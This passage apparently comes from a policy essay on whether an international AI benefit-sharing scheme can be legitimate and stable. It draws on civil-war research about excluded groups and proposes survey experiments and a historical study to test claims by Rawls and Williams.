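Leaving the poor out of a scheme may eventually threaten the peace it is meant to secure. In Williams's terms, a scheme that claims authority over people but leaves them exposed to hunger and violence gives them no reason not to revolt, though they may lack the means to do so.

Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min found in 2010 that ethnic groups excluded from state power were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power or could mobilise more people. By contrast, James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that civil war depended mainly on conditions that favour insurgency, such as weak government and rough terrain, and that measures of grievance explained little. Exclusion seems most dangerous when the excluded group is large or well organised. Those with the least leverage are the least likely to cause trouble, so fear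 of rebellion gives a leader only a weak reason to help them.

Countries excluded from an AI agreement can undermine it without openly opposing it. A state that had no part in writing the rules and gains nothing from them could host a data centre for a foreign lab that wants to escape those rules. Poor countries with unreliable electricity would be bad hosts, but a middle-income country with cheap power could be a good one. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that if rivalry between the United States and China continues to shape benefit sharing, most of the world could lose access to AI's benefits in the short term and a place in AI governance in the long term.

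Including more people may also make a settlement last. Desirée Nilsson found in 2012 that peace was 64% less likely to fail when the agreement included civil society groups, such as churches and trade unions. This may be partly because negotiators find it easier to include such groups in conflicts that are already easier to end.

If cheap AI let small groups carry out serious cyberattacks or make dangerous pathogens, far more people would have the means to do harm. A leader would then have more reason to reduce grievances everywhere, but could also spend the money on surveillance.

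### Testing the claims about legitimacy

Researchers could test whether paying the powerful makes people less willing to support a scheme. But no survey can show whether the scheme has a right to people's compliance, because that depends on whether Rawls, Williams or somebody else is right about what legitimacy requires.

Researchers could describe the same AI fund, with the same payments, to every participant and randomly vary whether the stated reason is to prevent a race, to be fair, or both. Other versions could vary whether the poor receive a share and whether only powerful countries vote. To detect a five-point difference in support reliably, the researchers would need about 1,400 people for each version. They should run the experiment in a leading state, a rival and several poor countries, and ask participants to give up part of their fee to support the fund, since people can say they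 approve without giving anything up.

If the reason for a payment made little difference to public support, the claim that stability payments destroy that support would look weak. If support fell sharply when the fund paid a rival but recovered when the poor also received a share, that would be a practical argument for a mixed fund.

Rawls's claim about stability needs historical evidence. Researchers could collect agreements in which one side paid another for restraint and the balance of power later shifted, then count how often the stronger party dropped the terms. They would have to include little-known agreements that collapsed quickly, because a list of famous survivors such as Bismarck's insurance would make payments for peace look more durable than they are.
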